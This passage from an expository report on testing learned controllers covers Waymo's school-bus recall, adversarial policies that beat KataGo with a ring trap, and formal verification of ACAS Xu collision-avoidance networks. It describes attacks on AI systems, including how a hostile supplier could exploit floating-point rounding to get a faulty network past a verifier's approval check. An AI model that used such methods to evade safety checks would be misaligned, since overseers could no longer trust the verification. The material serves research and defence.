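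These results are weaker evidence of lost ability than the word "regression" suggests. V-JEPA 2's accuracy was 48.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44.1% to 53.0%, so it did no better than chance on this benchmark. The 114 pairs it lost and the 100 it gained probably reflect only a change in which guesses happened to be right. The study also covered NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano, which got 70.6% right and so had measurable ability that it could lose, but neither change to the test program involved that model.

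Huo and colleagues acknowledge that they examined both changes after the fact, on one system, and chose how to count regressions after seeing the results. With two models and one synthetic benchmark, they can't say how often test programs go wrong like this, but they show that it can happen without a crash or a suspicious score. They recommend treating the test program as part of the system under test, with its own version number. openpilot's developers do something similar on a small scale by storing the version of the code that produced each set of reference outputs.

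### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, traffic in both directions on a two-lane road must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus flashes red lights and swings out an arm with a stop sign. State rules differ for wider roads (Education Week, 2026). In December 2025, Waymo recalled its robotaxi software because some of the cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on too early.

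Waymo's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo had designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car would slow or stop for a school bus as it should. But while the car was yielding, the software could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

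The harmful decision came from this older feature, which had caused no such trouble before the release of 20 August 2025. That release reached the fleet broadly in mid-September and changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo does not say in the report whether it had retrained a network or changed the method in some other way.

Testing one part at a time can easily miss this kind of fault. If engineers replay the older feature with predictions recorded before August, its output matches the reference exactly, just as plannerd's does when comma.ai installs a new network. If they replay the prediction software, the output differs in many scenes, as they intended. They would see the car drive off only if they ran both parts together in a scene with a stopped bus. Replaying old school-bus stops through the complete software might well have revealed the fault, since cars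 running the previous release had waited at those stops. The recall report does not describe what tests the August release passed.

Waymo discovered the fault from its cars' behaviour on the road. On 22 September, one of them slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had pulled in its arm. Waymo's monitoring detected this, and the company later identified it as the first known case. In October, its engineers traced a rise in the rate at which cars were passing stopped buses to the new predictions. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises waiting for a stopped school bus over clearing the way.

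The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which had the correction by the time Waymo filed the report. NHTSA lists 12 traffic citations that Waymo linked to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

The regulator had meanwhile learned of a case from the press. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened an investigation on 17 October into an incident in Atlanta, which also took place on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and away down the other side. This may or may not be the event in Waymo's report. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's explanation that the lights and the stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. If that is right, the Atlanta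 car may have had a different problem from the one that Waymo corrected in November.

Ordinary test driving would have been a poor way to find the fault. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. The faulty release was in wide use for eight or nine weeks, or about 17 million miles, and led to 12 known citations, about one for every 1.4 million miles. At that rate, a million-mile test drive would have had about an even chance of producing no citations. The true rate of violations was surely higher, since many never lead to a citation, but the fault was still rare per mile. It was probably much more common per stopped school bus, so a test consisting only of encounters with stopped school buses would have needed far fewer miles.

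### Violations after the update

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin, Texas, where the school district counts violations using cameras on its buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, the district complained on 20 November of five violations since a letter from Waymo dated 5 November. These are weak evidence against the correction, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road in the mornings and afternoons, when the buses run. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

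In December, the district let Waymo test two cars in a parking lot with seven buses from different manufacturers. This was a sensible way to check whether the software recognises different patterns of lights, but it didn't reproduce a busy road, and more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists incidents on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. On 19 December, according to Education Week, a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross the street to the bus.

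A remote assistant's mistake led to the incident of 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. On a road with several lanes in each direction, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to the remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

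The software had arguably worked better than the person in that case. But Waymo designed the arrangement that let one wrong answer override a correct stop, so the mistake still belongs to its system. NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in the first question of *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), to explain what part remote assistance plays in deciding whether a car may proceed past a stopped school bus.

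There was at least one later case, on 25 March 2026, when a Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Austin, as Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports.

On 9 November 2026, the regulator announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars. A recall query is an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the regulator wants to find out what caused them.

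The correction may have had an effect even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year has passed since, so the total could be higher after the correction even if incidents became much less frequent. Waymo claims a "material improvement" since the update and told Reuters that it had received no citations since March, though part of that time was school holidays. Still, the record so far suggests that the correction helped and that the cars also had other problems with school buses. Education Week counts nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, some of which may predate the August release.

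### Are the cars safer anyway?

Waymo argues that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. Human drivers do set a low standard. Education Week cites an estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year across the country, and Waymo said in a statement quoted by CBS News that Austin had more than 10,000 a year before a recent decline. Waymo had about two dozen violations there by January. These totals don't show whether its cars do better, because they make up only a small part of Austin's traffic. The right comparison is violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for people and for robotaxis.

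Waymo has said, without giving an exact figure, that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week. NHTSA asked for the exact number for each car. Suppose the cars encountered 2,000 school buses with their signals on each week and went 20 school weeks without a violation. By the rule of three, the violation rate would then be below about one in 13,000 encounters, with 95% confidence. That would be good evidence of careful driving around school buses, provided that someone noticed every violation and that the software did not get worse at this during the 20 weeks, neither of which a lack of citations establishes.

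The company's crash record deserves more weight than its citation record because it covers far more driving and measures harm directly. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes a statement in which Waymo's chief safety officer claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives a consistent figure, a 92% reduction, also taken from the company. None of the school-bus violations in Waymo's recall report led to a collision. This may be partly because, as Waymo points out in the report, the cars' sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working as they drove past the buses.

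However, a crash record averages all driving, so like accuracy, it can stay good or improve while the cars get worse at handling one kind of situation. Cars that illegally pass a school bus rarely hit anyone, so the August release could have increased the risk to schoolchildren severalfold without visibly changing the number of injuries. The record also combines many software releases. It supports the claim that Waymo's cars have on the whole been much safer than human drivers, but it is much weaker evidence about how the next release will behave near a school.

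### Replaying a failure

After an incident, engineers can add the recording to their stored cases and replay it with every later release. This protects against the return of a known fault, but how much more it can prove depends on what went wrong.

Suppose a recording shows a car that waits for a bus and then leaves too early. Engineers can replay it to check that the corrected software does not command the car to leave at that moment. They can't continue the replay past that point, because the later images come from a car that was already driving past the bus. They need a simulator or a real bus to test whether the corrected car would wait until the bus's stop arm went in.

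The recording from 12 January is also difficult to use because it contains the assistant's answer. Any software that follows its assistants' answers will drive past the bus again when engineers replay the recording. That would count as a failure under a strict oracle, but changing the driving network would not help. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, or train its assistants better. It would have to test people as well as software to find out whether either change works.

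Engineers can learn more from a recorded failure by varying it in a simulator. They can move the bus, hide its lights behind a lorry, send other cars past it, or have the assistant answer wrongly. A search program can look for combinations that make the car leave too early. This would be a reasonable way to find faults like those in Atlanta and Austin before they occur. But someone has to choose what to vary, so the search will cover only the kinds of situation they had in mind.

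Waymo's next recalls did not involve school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from May, concerns cars that might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from July, concerns cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. One of the causes Waymo gives is that the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. This resembles the school-bus fault, in which the sensible aim of clearing the way overrode a more important one. Replaying school-bus stops would not have tested the car in a construction zone, but an engineer who recognised the pattern could have searched the software for other aims that might conflict.

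## Go programs that lose to a weak opponent

Go programs let researchers study what ordinary testing misses without the complications of cameras and roads. The strongest ones are learned controllers whose moves affect the positions they face next. Searching for situations that make a car drive past a school bus requires a simulator and an argument that its pictures are realistic. In Go, the game itself is the simulator. A computer can play millions of complete games, an opponent may try any legal move, the rules decide who won, and a loss harms nobody.

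In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### At least 100 wins in 200 games

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains how he built it. A neural network takes in the position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search program then uses these outputs to choose which continuations to explore. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

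The network learned from games that KataGo played against itself, starting from random play. Training adjusted the weights so that the network better predicted the eventual winner and the moves the search favored. The 2019 training run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days.

About once every million training samples, the system produced a candidate network, which replaced the current network if it won at least 100 of 200 games against it. This is a regression test on outcomes. Comparing individual moves with stored ones would instead penalise improvements. The test also has a better oracle than any available for driving or medical scans, because the rules of Go determine who won.

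The test is "fairly lightweight", as Wu says. A candidate exactly as strong as the current network passes about 53% of the time, and one that wins only 45% of its games still passes about 9% of the time. A larger match would measure strength against the current network more precisely, but the candidate would still play no other opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays paper would pass such a test with a perfect score against one that always plays rock, but it would lose every game to scissors, which the old program always beat.

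Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that in games like Go, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become less common as players get stronger. If so, a network that beats a long line of predecessors should also beat weaker opponents of any kind.

### An attacker at beginner level

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. They could submit any position to KataGo's network and read its outputs, but did not use its weights. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold.

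The first attacker took advantage of passing. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules used, an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. The attacker left stones scattered through KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as if it had won, and the attacker passed too. KataGo won three games in a sample of 250. Its network predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, when it was one move from losing by 86.

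Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under these rules, though the result may look like a technicality because human players would normally agree to remove the scattered stones. They then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,600 games against the patched version. The patch also created a new fault, because in some positions passing is the only good move. Another attacker found those positions and consistently beat the patched program, though this attacker lost to the original.

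Repeating the first search against the patched version produced a more serious attack. The attacker places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it. KataGo's stones form a ring, which the attacker then surrounds. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which an amateur would do without much thought. Instead it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

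This attacker won all 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human. The attacker won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, where the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer.

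More search helps. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing mistake, raising the search from 1,600 to 500,000 visits led it to a winning move. But in five harder positions, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. The search relies on the network's own estimates, so it is a poor check on errors in those estimates.

Wang and colleagues estimate that training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, about 14% of their minimum estimate for KataGo. A later estimate puts the share at 10%. The attacker played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

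The attacker is not good at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and in more than 2,300 public games on an online server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The results form the kind of cycle that strong play was supposed to remove: amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a beginner would normally win none. An expert on the team learned the attack from game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

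### Why 57 million games did not expose it

In self-play, the same network chooses the moves for both sides. If it wrongly rates a surrounded ring as safe, it doesn't defend the ring when playing the side that owns it, or attack the ring when playing the other side. The mistake therefore doesn't lose games, and self-play produces no training signal to correct it.

Wu added variety by starting some games with unusual openings or free stones and having the system try an alternative move in 2.5% of positions. But random variation rarely produces a long plan. If the trap requires 20 particular moves, and a self-play opponent would choose each with a probability of one in ten, it would complete the trap once in 10²⁰ games. An attacker that learns can build on partial success. It can learn even from games it loses, because training also teaches its network to predict who will own each point at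 the end.

If none of the 57 million self-play games had contained the error, the rule of three would have given an upper bound on its frequency of about one in 19 million games. That bound would have applied only to self-play, and KataGo made the error in nearly every game against this attacker.

Self-play is a plausible but unproven cause of this weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) call it "a likely remaining candidate" in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after ruling out one alternative, the type of network. They have not trained a strong program without self-play to see whether the weakness disappears.

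### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the ring trap was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the newest network beat the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games even without search, according to the attackers' project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*. A developer using that attacker as a regression test would have concluded that the repair worked. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a variant of the same trick.

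Tseng and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, tested later networks from this programme and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against each new attacker and the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the second, they suspected that KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, might have trouble recognising large rings. They replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

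| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker wins | Attacker's computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
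| Prepared positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary for general readers, describes a new fault called the "gift", in which KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that was almost certain to be captured.

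Some of these defences worked better than the table suggests. The new attacker beat the nine-round network 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% of the time at 4,096. The transformer result is also weaker evidence against that defence than it appears, because Tseng and colleagues had trained the network for only 563 processor-days and the attacker's total includes the original attacker's training. Adapting the original attacker to the transformer took about 400 processor-days.

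The nine-round defence weakened the network's ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo network beat the defended one in 66% of games, so Wu's acceptance test would almost certainly have rejected the more robust network. A developer who cares about both strength and robustness needs a test for each, and has to decide how much ordinary strength to give up.

The rounds also show that an adversarial test can make a network look more robust than it is. The attackers trained against the fifth, sixth and eighth defended networks did rather badly, but the ninth attacker beat all three networks, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that the three networks were no more robust than the last one.

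*Position* (2025) describes the same pattern in other fields, where defences answer particular attacks and usually fail against different ones. In Go, Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attacker took little computation. Producing new attackers was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computation as the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a search method that uses less computation. It trains no attacker and looks directly for varied situations in which a program does badly. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't settle whether the ring still beats current networks.

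### What the search needed

The attackers found these faults through behaviour alone. Unlike the searches for worst-case noise in medical scans, their search did not calculate gradients through the system under attack. They could read its move probabilities for any position, which an ordinary player cannot do, but the expert who copied the trick saw only moves on a board. KataGo's developers had the weights, the code and the complete training history, but no opponent with a reason to look for the fault, and they had not found it.

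Wang and colleagues then compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in only one of them. A few groups of activations in layer 26 differed clearly between the two positions, and training on ring positions had changed the same groups. This inspection may help explain the fault, but the researchers knew which positions to compare only because the search had already found the trick.

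Internal information could also guide the search. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes three attacks on a model that generates game moves. Two use only the model's outputs. One chooses the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The other chooses the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, to steer the game into unfamiliar positions. The third attack uses a probe, a small program that uses the model's activations to infer the board position the model appears to represent, and chooses the move after which this inference is least accurate.

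A developer could add adaptive search to the acceptance test by training a new attacker against each candidate, with a fixed budget, and rejecting candidates that lose too often. This would have caught the ring trap. But the stalled attackers in the nine-round experiment show that a pass could be weak evidence of robustness.

### Does a board game say anything about machines?

The 97% win rate doesn't measure how often a learned controller would fail in ordinary use. A Go attacker chooses half of all the moves and can practise against the same frozen opponent a million times. In traffic, by contrast, most road users are trying to avoid a crash, and someone who wants to cause one has easier ways to do it than training a program.

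The objection is weaker against the argument about testing. A car company that tests new software on recordings made by the previous version covers mainly the situations that the previous version got into. Similarly, KataGo's networks were exposed mainly to positions that KataGo tended to create. The ring trap also doesn't require superhuman precision, because people can carry it out from memory against several programs. If a weakness is that broad, a controller might run into something like it by accident, although experiments in Go can't show how often.

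Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be unusually easy to defend. The program is far better than any human, the opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and resisting attacks is part of playing well. A camera-guided controller has none of these advantages, but engineers can add brakes, speed limits and independent monitors around it, which a Go program lacks. Go also has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to check, whereas a controller that takes in only a few numbers may be small enough for a proof to cover every input.

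## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Formal verification works best on a small network that takes a few measurements as input and whose required behavior engineers can write as inequalities. The most studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the FAA created to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system now on airliners.

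### A two-gigabyte table and 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table. Its designers treated an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results and computed the best advisory for a huge number of situations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts the size of the table at more than two gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table. They began with one network and later used 45, which together need less than three megabytes.

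The system takes in seven quantities. Two of them select the network: the time τ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values, and the previous advisory, which has five possible values. The remaining five are the network's inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | up to 60,760 feet, or ten nautical miles |
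| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | speed of the drone | 100 to 1,200 feet a second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet a second |

Each network outputs five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

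The table gives testers a reference output for every situation it lists. But the networks also produce scores for situations between the entries, and testers cannot check those scores by comparing them with the table.

### Two rules as inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks ought to have. One concerns a head-on encounter. If the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In numbers, whenever

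1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the score for "clear of conflict" must be higher than the lowest of the other four scores. A ψ close to π, or 3.14, means that the two aircraft have opposite headings.

Another property concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone. "Clear of conflict" should then never be the worst option. So whenever

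ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60,

its score must be lower than the highest of the other four.

For each rule, the verification program, called a solver, either finds an input within the limits that breaks the claim about the scores or shows that no such input exists.

### A network as a set of linear cases

Each of the 300 units is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). When z is negative, the unit outputs 0 and is called off. Otherwise it outputs z unchanged. Once the solver fixes which units are off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Standard methods can then quickly decide whether any input within linear limits makes the formula break a linear inequality.

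Here is a network with one input x and two units:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 1), y = a − b.

Suppose the rule is that y must not exceed 1.5 for any x from −2 to 3. Two units, each on or off, make four cases:

| Unit a | Unit b | Inputs in this case | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| on | on | x ≥ 1 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| off | on | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1, which is impossible | none |

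The output never exceeds 1, so the rule holds for all infinitely many inputs in the range. If the rule had limited y to at most 0.9, the solver would have found a violation in the case where only a is on, for example at x = 0.95.

With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to list. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method keeps the number of cases manageable on the hardest examples. Their program, Reluplex, therefore delays splitting units into cases. It treats each unit's input z and output as separate quantities and solves the linear equations first. It then repairs any unit whose output does not equal max(0, z), and splits that unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs have failed to fix it.

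Each split also narrows the possible values in the rest of the network. If the solver can show that another unit's z must be positive, that unit is on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often narrowed the ranges enough to settle all the others.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

| Property, in brief | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
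| 1. Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" is never worst | 36 | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Head-on intruder: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved on all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder directly ahead, flying away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved on all | 3.5 hours |
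| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Near intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
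| 10. Far intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

This was a considerable advance over earlier programs, which had handled networks with 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues also tried five general-purpose solvers on eight much simpler problems about these networks, and no solver finished more than three within the limit of four hours per problem.

Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score badly after a turn even when the intruder is far away, which means the fault was in the rule. A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how common the violations are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counts 34 violating networks rather than 35, and calculates that for one of them at least 2.35% of the inputs covered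 by the rule violate it.

The violation of property 8 was a real defect, since the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce. Engineers had already noticed the discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. In this case, eleven hours of computation confirmed what output-level testing had already found with less computation.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points on one network. Three points were robust to the largest change they tried, and each of the other two had a nearby input with a different advisory. It is hard to tell whether such an input is an error, because the advisory has to change somewhere. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports that specialists in ACAS Xu looked at adversarial inputs from one of the networks and dismissed them as small-range or border cases. A rule about head-on encounters is more useful because it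 follows from the system's purpose.

### Bounds first, then cases

Newer solvers first calculate limits on the output, and split cases only where those limits are too loose. In the two-unit network, with x between −2 and 3, a lies between 0 and 3 and b between 0 and 2. Taken separately, these ranges allow y to reach 3. That limit is too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5, because it combines a = 3 with b = 0, which no single x produces.

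Linear bound propagation gives tighter limits by keeping track of how each unit depends on x. If a unit's z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the solver may choose any α from 0 to 1. To limit y from above, it needs the upper line for a and the lower line for b:

y ≤ 0.6x + 1.2 − α(x − 1).

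With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 3. With α = 0.6, x cancels out and the limit is 1.8 everywhere. This is much lower but still above 1.5, so the solver splits unit b. If b is off, x is at most 1, so a and y are at most 1. If b is on, x is at least 1, so a = x and y = 1. One split completes the proof, without considering the four cases separately.

The program α,β-CROWN applies this method to large networks. It adjusts the values of α for all units by following the gradient, uses a second set of adjustable numbers, β, to account for the splits it has made, and runs the calculations on a graphics processor.

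α,β-CROWN won the latest VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 programs and 24 sets of problems in the main track. In the previous year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams had competed on 16 sets. The 2026 problems still include 186 about ACAS Xu, based on the ten properties of 2017. Some of these once took days, and the organisers now allow 116 seconds for each.

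α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. The main track lists 3,373 problems, so it solved about 94% if both counts cover the same set. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

The networks vary greatly in size:

| Problem set | Weights and other parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 30 |
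| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

A proof about the largest network is not necessarily the most impressive, because proofs also differ in the range of inputs they cover. The image problems typically concern whether small changes to one picture can change its label, while some ACAS Xu rules cover a wide range of distances and speeds.

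The 94% also doesn't show how often verification would succeed on an engineer's own network. The organisers need problems that separate good programs from bad ones, so some contributors removed the easy ones, and all had to respect time limits. One contributor tested α,β-CROWN more systematically, on 60,000 robustness problems for six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With 1,000 seconds per problem, 5% remained undecided.

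### Errors in the solver and in the arithmetic

A proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, whose developer blames a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. The organisers can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input, but they have no comparable check for a claimed proof, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other program finds a violation. Some problem sets address this by hiding violations that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

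Even a bug-free solver's proof may not apply to the network as it runs on a computer, because solvers usually reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round the result of every step. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while adding the same three numbers in another order gives 1. Two computers that add up a network's weighted sums in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs.

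In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this to attack MIPVerify, a solver that should either prove a property or find a violation. They took an image that the solver had certified as robust and dimmed it until the solver could only just certify it. They then searched the certified neighbourhood for the image closest to getting a different label, and made random changes to it of about two ten-millionths of the brightness range until rounding errors made the network mislabel it, even though the solver had certified that no image in that neighbourhood would be mislabelled. Each way of running the network has its own rounding errors, so Jia and Rinard had to search separately for each. They also showed that someone who can design the network can exploit rounding errors in CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on.

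A hostile supplier could use the second attack to get a bad network through an approval check. Rounding is less of a danger in collision avoidance, because nobody can control an intruder's measured position to seven decimal places, and sensor noise is far larger than the changes Jia and Rinard made. An engineer can also prove that the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds the lowest score by more than the largest possible rounding error. Jia and Rinard recommend solvers that account for rounding, or networks that calculate in whole numbers. Reluplex only monitored its own rounding errors, which Katz and colleagues acknowledge does not guarantee correct results.

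VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 for the same reason. A counterexample now refutes another program's proof only if the input is exactly within the stated limits and the network, run on a fixed software version, violates the property with no tolerance. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still give different results on other software.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

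Proving the ten properties does little to establish whether aircraft will collide. The head-on rule covers about one part in 40 million of the volume of a network's input range. At the speeds it specifies, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet a second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone sideways by only about 25 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the drone will still pass within 500 feet of the intruder, a near mid-air collision, even if all the networks obey the rule.

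Safety depends on how the closed loop behaves over a whole encounter. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that nobody had a proof that the 45 networks prevent collisions from every starting position. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) looked for such a proof. They generously assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

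Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Round positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks receive only a finite number of different inputs.
2. Divide all possible collisions into small groups, 1,267,200 of them in the first attempt.
3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory.
4. Run the networks on those earlier situations and discard the ones in which they would have given a different advisory.
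5. Repeat until nothing is left, which proves that this group of collisions cannot happen, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which gives a complete path to a collision.

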